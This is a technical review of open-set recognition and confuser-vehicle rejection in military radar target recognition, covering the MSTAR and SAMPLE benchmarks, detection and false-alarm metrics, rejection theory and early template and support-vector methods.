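# Open-set recognition and confuser vehicles in military target classification

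## Target recognition, confusers and what a fixed class list measures

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to target types. Armed forces collect more radar and infrared imagery than analysts can look through, so they use ATR to pick out the parts that analysts should examine. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines a target as any object of military interest. Traditionally that meant military craft such as tanks, but today it can include a commercial pickup with a mounted gun. The list of targets therefore depends on the mission, and a bulldozer may be a target in some missions but not others.

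Developers usually score ATR software on a fixed list of vehicle types. They train it on images of ten types, for example, then run it on new images of the same ten and count how many it names correctly. Scores on the standard radar version of this test are close to perfect. Shaya (2026) reached 99.1 percent accuracy with a general-purpose image network in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* In actual use, the images also include delivery trucks, farm machinery and military vehicles that are not on the list. A confuser is a non-target object, usually another vehicle, that could pass for a target, and the ten-type test contains none. Richards (2020), in *Multinomial Pattern Matching*, a set of slides from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, lists rejecting unknown target types among the basic requirements for ATR. Richards adds that defense users, unlike most commercial ones,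 will give up some detections to get fewer false alarms.

### How radar images a vehicle

Most public evidence on the problem comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses as it moves, and a processor builds a detailed image of the ground from the echoes. Each pulse sweeps through a range of frequencies, which lets the processor sort the echoes by distance. The antenna's motion shifts the frequency of the echoes slightly (the Doppler effect), which lets the processor sort them along the flight path. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that SAR is attractive for military use because it works at night and through cloud, and because man-made metal structures dominate the echoes.

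A radar image of a vehicle looks little like a photograph. Most surfaces scatter ordinary light in all directions, so a truck looks much the same in photographs taken a step apart. Radar echoes from a vehicle come mainly from flat plates and corners that send the pulse straight back. If the vehicle turns slightly, some of those bright points disappear and others appear. Richards illustrates this with a T-72 tank at 25, 26, 27 and 28 degrees, four views that would look nearly identical in photographs. Small parts also affect the image, because the radar wavelength in the main public data is only about 3 centimeters, which is smaller than an open hatch. The image also changes when the turret turns or crews add or remove fuel tanks, and it depends on the ground under the vehicle because pulses bounce between the two.

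One vehicle type thus produces many different images, and ATR software has to tolerate that variation. The same tolerance can cause it to accept vehicles of other types as matches.

### The recognition chain

Richards describes four stages in a typical SAR system. The cuer quickly scans the whole scene and separates possible target regions from the background, so it should throw out fields, trees and buildings. The indexer rejects any remaining regions that are obviously not targets and guesses the type and pose of the rest. The identifier compares each region with stored models for those guesses and computes match scores. It should reject any object that matches none of those models well. Confidence assessment then assigns a probability to each remaining target type. Developers long neglected this last stage, according to *An informative confidence metric for ATR* (2003), although a declaration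 is much less useful to an analyst without an estimate of its reliability.

An unfamiliar vehicle should get through the early stages, because they are meant to find vehicles. *Next-Gen SAR ATR* (Bray and Erteza, 2021) describes a later Sandia chain that looks for "vehicle-like" objects and adds a machine-learning filter against clutter, meaning background with no vehicle of interest in it. In a simple experiment, a network was trained to separate nine vehicle types from natural clutter and then tested on a tenth type, a bulldozer. It classified all 274 bulldozer images as targets, along with only 5 of 20,325 clutter images. That is a success for a clutter filter, but if bulldozers are not on the mission's list, the identifier receives 274 non-targets that it has to reject. The identifier's library is always finite; a Sandia demonstrator for the US Army from the same year, for example, could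 identify 34 military ground vehicles.

### MSTAR, SAMPLE and SAMPLE+

The standard benchmark is the public release of MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the defense research agency DARPA and Sandia produced the data in 1995 and 1996, with collections at Redstone Arsenal and Eglin Air Force Base (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, 2026). Researchers took it up quickly, and AFRL's *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004), compiled in October 2003, already lists more than 100 works.

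The release consists of chips, small images each cut out around one object. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes them as X-band radar images of 128 by 128 pixels, with a resolution of one foot, taken from all around each vehicle at roughly one-degree steps. In the usual ten-type test, the training chips were taken at a depression angle (how far below the horizontal the radar points) of 17 degrees and the test chips at 15 degrees.

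| Type | What it is | Training chips, 17° | Test chips, 15° |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2S1 | tracked self-propelled howitzer | 299 | 274 |
| BMP-2 | tracked infantry fighting vehicle | 698 | 587 |
| BRDM-2 | wheeled scout car | 298 | 274 |
| BTR-60 | wheeled personnel carrier | 256 | 195 |
| BTR-70 | wheeled personnel carrier | 233 | 196 |
| D7 | bulldozer | 299 | 274 |
| T-62 | tank | 299 | 273 |
| T-72 | tank | 691 | 582 |
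| ZIL-131 | general-purpose truck | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU-23-4 | tracked anti-aircraft gun | 299 | 274 |
| Total | | 3,671 | 3,203 |

The BMP-2 and T-72 rows each pool three individual vehicles with slightly different equipment. Some researchers keep only one vehicle per type, which reduces the totals to 2,747 and 2,425 in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025). The release also has chips of three types at 30 and 45 degrees, and chips of SLICY, a simple geometric test object that most researchers leave out.

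This test is easy even for what it is meant to measure. Training and test chips differ by two degrees in depression angle, and *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that they show the same vehicles in the same configuration and the same places. A classifier can therefore identify a vehicle's type from the ground around it. Shaya blanked the central 96 by 96 pixels of every chip, including the vehicle, then trained and tested on the remaining ground, and still got 73.3 percent, where guessing would give 10. When everything outside a central 64-pixel square was blanked instead, the score was 98.5 percent, so the vehicle alone is also enough for a high score.

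SAMPLE came later, also from AFRL, and pairs measured MSTAR chips with simulated ones. Radar flights are expensive, and *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* says the aim was to study how well software trained on simulated images works on real ones. Its makers adjusted each computer model, down to doors and hatches, to match photographs of the actual vehicle. The ten types are the 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70, T-72 and ZSU-23-4 from the table above, and five American vehicles: the M1 and M60 tanks, the M2 fighting vehicle, the M35 truck and the M548 tracked carrier. Camus and colleagues count 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing. They object that the views cover only 10 to 80 degrees of azimuth, the direction from which the radar images the vehicle, and that nobody in the field will have models matched so closely to the vehicles they meet.

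SAMPLE+ adds more MSTAR vehicles to SAMPLE so that some types can serve as unknowns, which makes confuser tests possible. However, the measured images still come from a single collection program in the 1990s.

### Closed and open tests

In a closed-set test, every object belongs to a class the system trained on. The system must choose one of those classes, so it would give an unknown object a known label, as *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2019) explains. Open-set recognition means identifying objects from known classes and rejecting all others. Its test set combines images from known classes with images from classes absent from training. Out-of-distribution detection is a broader term that covers any input that differs from the training data, including a known type of tank seen from a new angle.

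A confusion matrix, which tabulates the software's answers for each true vehicle type, shows the difference. Richards built models of four SAMPLE vehicles from simulated images, tuned them with ten measured chips per type, and tested them on measured chips of those four vehicles and the ZSU-23-4, which had no model. The table below combines all wrong names into one column.

| True vehicle | Correct name | Wrong target name | Rejected |
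|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2S1 | 0.397 | 0.092 | 0.512 |
| BMP-2 | 0.411 | 0.065 | 0.523 |
| BTR-70 | 0.500 | 0.022 | 0.478 |
| T-72 | 0.574 | 0.019 | 0.407 |
| ZSU-23-4 (no model) | none possible | 0.092 | 0.908 |

A closed-set test includes only vehicles from a fixed class list, and the software must assign each one to a class on that list. The usual MSTAR test is closed-set, and its confusion matrix has ten rows and ten columns. The matrix has no row for an eleventh vehicle, so errors on such a vehicle cannot lower the score, and it has no column for the correct answer, "unknown". A system that rejects every unlisted vehicle and one that labels them all T-72s can therefore both score 99 percent. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf make the related criticism that MSTAR evaluation is unrealistic because researchers know all the test targets in advance.

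### Kinds of non-target

The meaning of "clutter" varies between papers. *Definitions and Performance Measures* applies "clutter object" to anything, natural or man-made, that resembles a target but isn't one. Other researchers use "clutter" only for trees, buildings and open ground. The narrower use is more helpful because the bulldozer experiment shows that software can reject woodland almost perfectly and still be unable to reject a confuser vehicle.

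The most important distinction among confusers is whether the developers had images of them. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, divide SAMPLE+ this way. Ten types are mission targets, which the system should name. Three more are in-library confusers, whose images are used in training, without type labels, as examples of what to reject. The remaining types are out-of-library confusers, which appear only in the test. These labels depend more on a system's targets and training data than on the vehicle itself. A ZIL-131 is an in-library confuser for one system, an out-of-library confuser for another, and one of the ten target classes in the standard MSTAR test.

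Results on in-library confusers measure how well a system rejects vehicles its developers anticipated. To test it on vehicles they did not anticipate, researchers mostly rely on withheld classes, which are vehicle types left out of training. These are a reasonable substitute, but they tend to overstate performance when the withheld vehicles were imaged by the same radar at the same test ranges as the targets.

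Civilian vehicles are the confusers a fielded system is likely to meet most often, but MSTAR has almost none. The D7 and the ZIL-131 come closest. A newer data set, ATRNet-STAR, has 40 civilian models, which Shaya breaks down into 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles. A rejection rate measured on delivery vans is weak evidence about decoys, because a van resembles a target by accident, while a decoy's builder intends the resemblance and can keep improving it.

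### Detection, false alarms and the threshold

Open-set systems usually compute a score for how well an object fits the known classes and decline to name it when the score falls below a rejection threshold. (Some scores, Richards's among them, measure misfit, and then the system rejects above the threshold.) With s for the score and t for the threshold, two probabilities describe the result:

Pd = P(s ≥ t, given that the object is a target)

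Pfa = P(s ≥ t, given that the object is not a target)

The probability of detection (Pd) is the share of target images that the system declares to be targets. A T-72 that the system calls a BMP-2 still counts as detected. The probability of false alarm (Pfa) is the share of non-target images that the system declares to be targets. In Richards's test, Pd was 0.516 and Pfa was 0.092.

Pfa deserves less trust than Pd. Pd covers a fixed list of targets, but Pfa covers everything not on that list, and testers have only a few non-targets to represent it. Richards's 0.092, for example, is a figure for one vehicle, the ZSU-23-4. Setting a threshold to aim for a chosen Pd takes only images of targets, but aiming for a chosen Pfa takes images of non-targets.

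Lowering the threshold raises both the probability of detection and the probability of false alarm (Pfa). In *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection* (Zelnio, Ross and Bryant, 2005), the improved detector found 65 percent of targets with Pfa on out-of-library confusers held at 0.1, and 90 percent at a threshold where Pfa was 0.35.

Neither number gives the probability that a particular declaration is correct, because that also depends on how common confusers are. Bray and Erteza note that an identifier cannot calculate its confidence correctly without the ratio of targets to confusers. In Richards's results, the system was correct 83.7 percent of the time when it named something, and his rates imply that target chips outnumbered ZSU-23-4 chips by about 2.7 to one. With ten confusers for every target and the same Pd, Pfa and naming accuracy, the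 share of correct declarations would drop to about 32 percent.

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold and report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots Pd against Pfa as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random known object scores higher than a random unknown one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC can hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates. If the scores of targets and non-targets follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 means a Pd of about 0.85 at a Pfa of 0.1 but only 0.50 at a Pfa of 0.01, and a military user may well need the lower Pfa. AUROC also ignores whether accepted objects get the right name. *SmoothOperator* (2026) therefore also uses the open-set classification rate, which combines correct naming of known objects with wrongful acceptance of unknown ones across all thresholds.

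The meaning of "positive" varies between papers, so readers need to check it before comparing results. In military usage, a positive is a declared target, and a false alarm is a non-target that the system declares to be a target. Many papers on open-set recognition instead count a flagged unknown as the positive. For Flynn and colleagues, a true positive is a confuser that the system correctly flags, and a false positive is a mission target that it wrongly flags as a confuser. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but the individual rates differ. A true-positive rate of 0.95 with a false-positive rate of 0.10 means a Pd of 0.95 and a Pfa of 0.10 in the military convention, but a Pd of 0.90 and a Pfa of 0.05 in that of Flynn and colleagues.

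## What theory says about rejecting unknown objects

A classifier assigns a label to every possible chip, but a closed-set test checks only a few of those labels. The usual MSTAR test uses 3,203 chips, a tiny fraction of the images that 16,384 pixels can form.

Two systems can agree on every possible chip of a known vehicle and still disagree on every other chip. If one calls every unlisted vehicle a T-72 and the other rejects them all, their Pfa is 1 and 0 respectively, as long as no confuser produces a chip identical to a known vehicle's. A third system could reach any Pfa in between by accepting some of the remaining chips and rejecting the others. All three would have the same Pd, and testing more chips of known vehicles would not separate them, so closed-set accuracy places no bound on Pfa.

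These systems are contrived. Real training methods produce some classifiers far more often than others, so accuracy and Pfa may well be correlated among the networks people actually build. But researchers can only establish that correlation by including unknown objects in the test. Inferring Pfa from known vehicles alone requires an assumption about where the images of unknown objects fall.

### Chow's rule and confident errors

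The classic rejection rule comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). It uses the posterior of each class, which is the probability of that class given the image. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, the system picks the class with the largest posterior, but rejects the image when the expected loss from an error exceeds a fixed loss for rejecting. If every error has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1 minus the largest posterior, so the system rejects whenever that posterior falls below a fixed threshold. No other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate, provided every object belongs to a known class.

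A small example shows what happens without that proviso. Let each object yield a single measurement x. Measurements of class 1 follow a normal distribution centered at -1, those of class 2 a normal distribution centered at +1, both with variance 1, and the classes are equally common. With φ for the standard normal density, Bayes' rule gives

P(class 2 | x) = φ(x - 1) / [φ(x - 1) + φ(x + 1)] = 1 / (1 + exp(-2x))

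If the system rejects an object when its largest posterior is below 0.9, it rejects everything between about -1.10 and 1.10, which includes 52 percent of the known objects. Even this strict rule accepts an object with x = 10 as class 2, because its posterior for that class differs from 1 by only about two in a billion. But class 2 produces a value of 10 or more only about once in nine billion billion draws, and class 1 does so even less often, so the object almost certainly belongs to neither class.

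The error arises because the posterior depends on the ratio of the two densities, not on their size. At x = 10, the density of class 2 is about 10^-18 and that of class 1 is about 2 × 10^-27. Both are negligible, but the first is about 485 million times the second. Chow's rule rejects objects that fall between two classes, such as a blurred personnel carrier that could be a BTR-60 or a BTR-70. It accepts an object far out on one side of the boundary because the posterior for the class on that side is close to 1.

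More training data would not help here, since the example already uses the exact posterior. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about methods that measure uncertainty about a network's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as known examples accumulate, whether or not unknown objects exist. In the paper's experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unknowns got worse as the training set grew. Li, Lu and colleagues also tested 14 image networks with scores based on class uncertainty. At thresholds that accepted 95 percent of known photographs, the networks accepted on average more than 60 percent of unknown ones. That figure comes from everyday photographs and does not carry over to radar, but the mechanism does not depend on the sensor.

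### Open space risk

Bapst, Tran and colleagues (2017), in the Sandia slides *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models*, observe that closed-set training models the differences between classes rather than what members of one class have in common. It does not model the infinitely large space away from the data, so nothing in the training makes the classifier respond sensibly to inputs there.

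Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a way to measure the resulting danger. Let f(x) be 1 where the system recognizes a class and 0 elsewhere. Let O be the open space, meaning the region far from any training example, and let S be a large ball that contains the class's training examples and the part of the open space that the system accepts. The open space risk is

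R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Open space risk, R_O(f), is the share of the accepted volume that lies far from the training data. Scheirer and colleagues chose volume because nobody has grounds for preferring one label over another that far from the data. They define open-set recognition as minimizing R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

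In the two-class example, everything below -4 or above +4 counts as open space. Chow's rule with the 0.9 cutoff accepts everything below -1.10 or above +1.10. If S runs from -10 to 10, the accepted length is 17.8, of which 12 is open space, so the open space risk is 12/17.8, or 0.67. If S runs from -100 to 100, the risk is 0.97, and it approaches 1 as S grows. A rule that accepts only values between -5 and 5 has a risk of 0.2 however large S becomes. Bounded decision regions limit the risk because the accepted volume stays finite as the space around it grows.

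Many classifiers do not bound the region they assign to a known class. For example, a linear support vector machine divides the space with a plane and labels everything on one side as the target class, however far away it is. Scheirer and colleagues added a second plane, which excludes much of that space, but two planes cannot enclose a region in a space of many dimensions. A matcher that accepts only images within a fixed distance of a stored image does bound this region, as does OpenMax, a modified output layer for neural networks.

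A classifier with low open space risk can still have a high Pfa. The rule that accepts values from -5 to 5 would accept every confuser located at 0. Real confusers are not spread evenly through the space of possible images, because an unlisted truck looks much like the listed ones. Bounding the accepted region therefore removes errors far from the targets, such as those at x = 10, but leaves the harder ones near the targets. In many dimensions, small errors in a region's boundary also change its volume enormously. If an accepted region in the 16,384-dimensional space of chips extends 1 percent too far in every direction, its volume is more than 10^70 times what it should be, and nearly all of it counts as open space.

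### The best score depends on the unknowns

Volume stands in for how often unknown objects produce each image, which nobody knows. If that distribution were known, a result that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933 would give the best rejection rule.

Let p(x) be the density of target images and u(x) the density of images of unknown objects. A system accepts the images in some set A. Its Pd is the share of p inside A, and its Pfa is the share of u inside A. Let A* be the set of images with p(x) ≥ t·u(x) for some threshold t, and compare it with any set A whose Pfa is no higher. Images that only A* accepts have p(x) - t·u(x) ≥ 0, and images that only A accepts have p(x) - t·u(x) < 0. Adding up over all images gives

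Pd(A*) - Pd(A) ≥ t·[Pfa(A*) - Pfa(A)] ≥ 0

Thresholding the ratio p(x)/u(x) therefore detects at least as many targets as any rule with the same or a lower Pfa. Since this holds at every Pfa, the ratio also achieves the highest possible AUROC.

With t = 1, the inequality also implies that Pd minus Pfa cannot exceed 1 minus the overlap of the two distributions. If the overlap is 0.3, any system with a Pd of 0.9 must have a Pfa of at least 0.2.

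The best score depends on u(x), so it differs for different unknowns. Which of two given scores performs better can also change with the unknowns. In the two-class example, one system could use the largest posterior as its score and another the density p(x). With distance from 0, the largest posterior steadily rises and the density steadily falls. The two scores therefore put all objects in exactly opposite orders, and their AUROCs add up to 1 for any unknowns.

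| Location of the unknown objects | AUROC, largest posterior | AUROC, density |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher who places the withheld class at 0 would conclude that the posterior is perfect and density is useless, while one who places it at 10 would conclude the opposite. The conclusions reverse completely only because the two known classes are close together. If their centers were at -5 and +5, both scores would flag an object at 0.

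Evidence on how often rankings change in practice is mixed. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen uncertainty methods on photographs. The methods' rankings on unknowns similar to the known classes correlated with their rankings on very different unknowns, at 0.92 on one collection and 0.74 on another, so a method that did well on one kind mostly did well on the other. Li and colleagues found more sensitivity to the choice of unknowns when they adjusted a single method. Keeping only the 32 feature directions that best exposed one set of unknowns improved detection of that set but worsened detection of two others.

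Every rejection score amounts to a guess about u(x), as Zhang and Wischik (2022) show for several methods in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Rejecting images of low density is optimal if u(x) is constant, meaning that unknowns are spread evenly. Rejecting images on which the classifier is undecided, as measured by the entropy H(x) of its posteriors, is optimal if u(x) is proportional to exp(H(x))·p(x). With two classes, exp(H(x)) only ranges from 1 to 2, so the entropy score fits unknowns that appear almost exactly where known objects do, with somewhat more weight near the boundary between classes, which poorly describes a bulldozer among tanks.

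Assuming that unknowns are spread evenly can also fail badly. *FLatS* (2023) gives an example whose figures correspond to known objects with a standard deviation of 1 and unknowns with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the same center. The density of known objects is highest where the unknowns cluster, so using it to reject unknowns gives an AUROC of only 0.06. Zhang and Wischik use the same reasoning to explain the well-known finding that a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles.

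Whether unknown objects are evenly spread also depends on how the developer represents the image. Converting pixel brightness to a logarithmic scale changes which chips have low density, but it leaves the ratio p(x)/u(x) unchanged because both densities change by the same factor. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defends density scores by correctly noting that they are optimal in any representation where the unknowns are uniform, but choosing such a representation requires knowledge of the unknowns.

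A deployed system must also get the names right, which brings Chow's rule back in. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, proved that the best overall rejection score is

s(x) = r(x) + c·[π / (1 - π)]·u(x)/p(x)

Here r(x) is the expected loss from misnaming a known object, c is the extra loss from naming an unknown object instead of rejecting it, and π is the fraction of objects that are unknown. The system rejects an object when s(x) exceeds the loss from rejecting a known one. If no objects are unknown, π is 0 and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. For the object at x = 10, suppose unknowns are spread evenly from -20 to 20, only one object in a million is unknown, and c is 1. The first term is then two billionths and the second is about 50 billion, so the system rejects the object.

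Franc and colleagues also compared the terms on synthetic data, requiring the system to accept at least 70 percent of known objects and at most 20 percent of unknown ones. Using the density ratio alone, the system misclassified 15.7 percent of the known objects it accepted. Combining both terms reduced this to 13.3 percent, and r(x) alone could not meet the requirements. The choice of metric can change which method looks better, since r(x) alone scored higher than the density ratio on the open-set classification rate (0.86 to 0.82) but lower on AUROC (0.76 to 0.88).

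### Learning to reject from known objects alone

Developers have images of known vehicles, and perhaps of a few confusers, but they do not have u(x). In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when known examples alone are enough. They call detection learnable if, as the number of known examples grows, a single training method gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule, at a guaranteed rate, for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration.

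If every pair of known and unknown distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable for any set of rules that can both accept and reject. Known and unknown objects can then produce the same image, and whether to accept it depends on which unknowns exist. Training data from the known classes don't show which, so the method returns the same rule in every case. *SCOD* (2024) extends this result to the full task of naming known objects while rejecting unknown ones.

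Ruling out overlap is not enough either. Fang and colleagues proved that detection remains unlearnable under three conditions:

- For every image, at least one available rule rejects it.
- There is no limit to how many different images a rule may accept.
- The set of rules has a finite VC dimension. This is the largest number of images that the rules can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way.

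Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which makes learning possible in ordinary classification. Fang and colleagues proved similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the difficulty does not come from having to choose a threshold.

They also found cases where detection is learnable. For standard fully connected networks, when known and unknown objects don't overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible images is finite and the network is large enough. Digital chips meet the first condition, but at 256 brightness levels about 10^39,456 chips are possible, so the guarantee has no practical value. A more useful result applies when only finitely many known distributions are possible. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single rule is nearly optimal both for the known objects and against every unknown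 distribution that might accompany them. Another result assumes that one of the available rules is perfect and that known and unknown objects together cover the space of images without very thin or very dense patches.

Fang and colleagues had also conjectured that a finite VC dimension suffices whenever a perfect rule exists. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. In their counterexample, each rule accepts every point in the interval from 0 to 1 except one. The unknown objects all lie at a single point, so the rule that excludes it is perfect, but no sample of known objects shows which point it is. They also showed that when a share α of objects is unknown, no training method can keep its expected error below α(1 - α) in every case where known and unknown objects don't overlap. When half the objects are unknown,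 this bound is 25 percent.

The same paper is more encouraging about the benefits of extra structure. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish learning with a sample size fixed in advance from a weaker kind, in which the method always succeeds eventually but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need.

| Assumption about known and unknown images | Eventual success | Sample size fixed in advance |
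|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a given distance τ | Yes | Yes, if the known region has limited size |
| No overlap, and the known or the unknown density varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the known region has limited size |
| No overlap, and the known region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| No overlap, convex known region, known images have a density | Yes | No, even if the region has limited size |

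The "No" entries mean that the assumption does not guarantee success, and particular cases may still be easy.

### Structure that could make rejection possible

The assumption of a gap allows a simple method, which stores every training image and accepts a new image only if it lies within τ of a stored one. If every unknown image is more than τ away from every known one, Pfa is exactly zero from the first training image onward. Adding training images only raises Pd, because more of the known region then lies within τ of a stored image.

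For vehicles, that region is hard to cover because radar images vary so much with viewing angle and configuration. Covering azimuth alone in one-degree steps takes 360 images per vehicle. Ten depression angles and 36 turret positions would raise the number to 129,600, whereas the standard MSTAR training set has roughly 230 to 300 images of each individual vehicle. A larger τ can make up for missing views, but then fewer confusers lie safely outside it. However, known vehicles vary in a limited number of ways, so their images occupy a thin, bounded part of the space of chips. Simulated views or a good model of the radar could fill in that part much more cheaply than flights.

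Whether a gap exists also depends on what the software measures. A bus longer than any target is easy to reject if the features include length, but a network trained only to tell its targets apart may discard length if it doesn't help with that task. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A score based on distance between features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats. Training on many more classes helps because it makes a network learn more distinctions, but it does not fully solve the problem. Even with the largest network they tested, a classifier trained on both known and unknown images had an AUROC more than five points short of perfect on a difficult set.

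The other approach is to learn about u(x) from images of actual confusers. This replaces the guess about unknowns with data, at least for vehicles that resemble those in the images.

In both cases, the result depends on a quantity that data from the known classes can't supply. Images of targets are enough to set a threshold for a chosen Pd, and techniques such as conformal prediction can guarantee that Pd, but the images contain no information about τ. A developer can measure the distance from the targets to the confusers on hand but must assume it for any other vehicle, and this assumption is least safe for decoys.

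## Confuser tests with templates and support vector machines

Researchers began testing ATR software against confusers soon after the MSTAR images came out, long before neural networks dominated the field. In 1998 Timothy Ross and colleagues proposed principles for such tests, based on the Air Force's experience evaluating the MSTAR program's ATR system. Ross and Mossing (1999) described what the evaluators had learned. They stressed independence, which in practice means that the people who build a system should not control its test. They also wanted evaluations to cover extensibility and scalability, which are roughly how well a system performs in conditions beyond its training data and with a longer list of targets.

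It is hard to keep a test independent when the data are public. A developer who has every test image can try twenty settings and publish the best one, without intending to cheat. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping some images secret, but Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, warned users of their test problems, built from the public MSTAR images, that none of the data had been held back. The danger is greater for confusers than for targets because most early tests had only two or three confuser types, and a setting that happens to suit those types can look like a general ability to reject confusers.

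### The three-class benchmark

Many early tests used the same benchmark, in which the software has to identify three vehicle types and reject two others. It trains on one vehicle of each target type, and the test includes other vehicles of those types. The table's division of the targets comes from *Adaptive Boosting for Synthetic Aperture Radar Automatic Target Recognition*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues, and its image counts come from Wise and colleagues.

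| Type | Training vehicle, 17° | Chips | Test vehicles, 15° | Chips |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| BMP-2 | C21 | 233 | C21, 9563, 9566 | 587 |
| BTR-70 | C71 | 233 | C71 | 196 |
| T-72 | 132 | 232 | 132, 812, S7 | 582 |
| Total | | 698 | | 1,365 |

Of the 1,365 test chips, 777 show individual vehicles that were absent from training. Sun and colleagues still classified 1,360 chips (99.6 percent) correctly in a closed-set version with no confusers, which left almost no room for improvement on that part of the benchmark. Their method, AdaBoost, trains a series of simple classifiers, giving more weight each time to the images that earlier ones got wrong, and combines their votes.

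Nearly every MSTAR type outside the benchmark has 273 or 274 chips at 15 degrees, so two confuser types add about 548 non-target images. But those images show only two vehicles, and hundreds of views of one truck are weak evidence of how a classifier would handle other trucks.

Researchers also differed on which vehicles should be the confusers. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004), in *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, added two confusers to the two used in earlier work, and also ran a test with eight target types and two confusers. AdaptSAPS uses eight MSTAR types as targets, including the 2S1 howitzer. Its confusers are the D7 bulldozer, the ZIL-131 truck and SLICY, the geometric test object. SLICY is a poor stand-in for an unfamiliar vehicle, and it is the only confuser in six of the ten predefined test problems.

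Unlike the benchmark, AdaptSAPS lets the software learn during the test. The software starts with only 72 chips of a single T-72 and 72 chips of easy clutter. It then receives one image at a time, reports the probability that the image shows a target, and is given the right answer before the next image arrives. In the "Confusers" problem, 36 of the 120 images show SLICY, the truck or the bulldozer. Errors should fall as the software adapts, but these three objects stop being unknown after the first few answers. A lower error rate late in the sequence could therefore come from learning those objects, with no improvement on new ones.

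### Template matching

The simplest of the early methods compares a chip with stored images. A developer averages a vehicle's training chips over a narrow range of azimuths and keeps the result as a template. With ten-degree ranges, 36 templates cover one vehicle. To test a new chip x against a template m, the software lines the two up and computes the mean squared error over their K pixels:

MSE = (1/K) Σ (x_k - m_k)²

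A template classifier computes the error between the chip and every template, then picks the vehicle whose template gives the smallest error. If even that error is above a threshold, it rejects the chip. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a classifier of this kind in a system that pointed image analysts to possible targets.

The method accepts only chips close to a template, so its open space risk is low. Its weakness is that it squares pixel differences, so one pixel that is off by 10 units adds as much error as 100 pixels that are each off by 1. In a radar image, a bright point can disappear when the vehicle turns by a degree or two. A developer can store more templates, though Sun and colleagues object that large sets take too much memory and computation for real-time use. The developer can instead loosen the threshold, but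 this lets in more confusers.

A statistical model can include how much each part of the image normally varies. In *Target-centered models and information-theoretic segmentation for automatic target recognition*, Devore and O'Sullivan (2003) estimated the statistical properties of the reflections from each part of a scene and used them to predict the radar's output at any pose. To reject confusers, they developed two-sided tests, which can detect departures from the model in either direction. If every pixel is modeled as varying around zero with a known spread, a blank chip has the highest possible probability density. A threshold on density alone would accept it as an excellent match, but a two-sided test can reject it for varying too little.

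### Support vector machines with Gaussian kernels

A support vector machine learns a boundary between classes and describes it with a subset of the training images, the support vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, the score of a chip x for one class is

f(x) = b + Σ a_i exp(-‖x - x_i‖² / 2σ²)

Here the x_i are the support vectors. The weight a_i is positive for images of the class and negative for images of other classes, b is a constant, and σ controls how far each support vector's influence reaches. That influence falls to about 1 percent of its maximum at a distance of 3σ and to less than four millionths at 5σ, so the score of a chip far from all the support vectors is practically b.

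If the acceptance threshold is above b, the system rejects everything far from its training images, so the accepted region is bounded. Zhao and Principe drew attention to this property in 2001, when they tested support vector machines on radar images of vehicles with and without confusers. The machines with Gaussian kernels formed a bounded region around each class and rejected confusers better. However, the kernel alone does not guarantee a bounded region, because if b is above the threshold, the system accepts every chip that is far enough from the training images.

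Even when the region is bounded, σ determines its size. A small σ makes the machine reject unfamiliar views of known targets, and a large one makes it accept other vehicles that look similar. Ordinary training doesn't identify the best σ, because many values may separate the known classes equally well.

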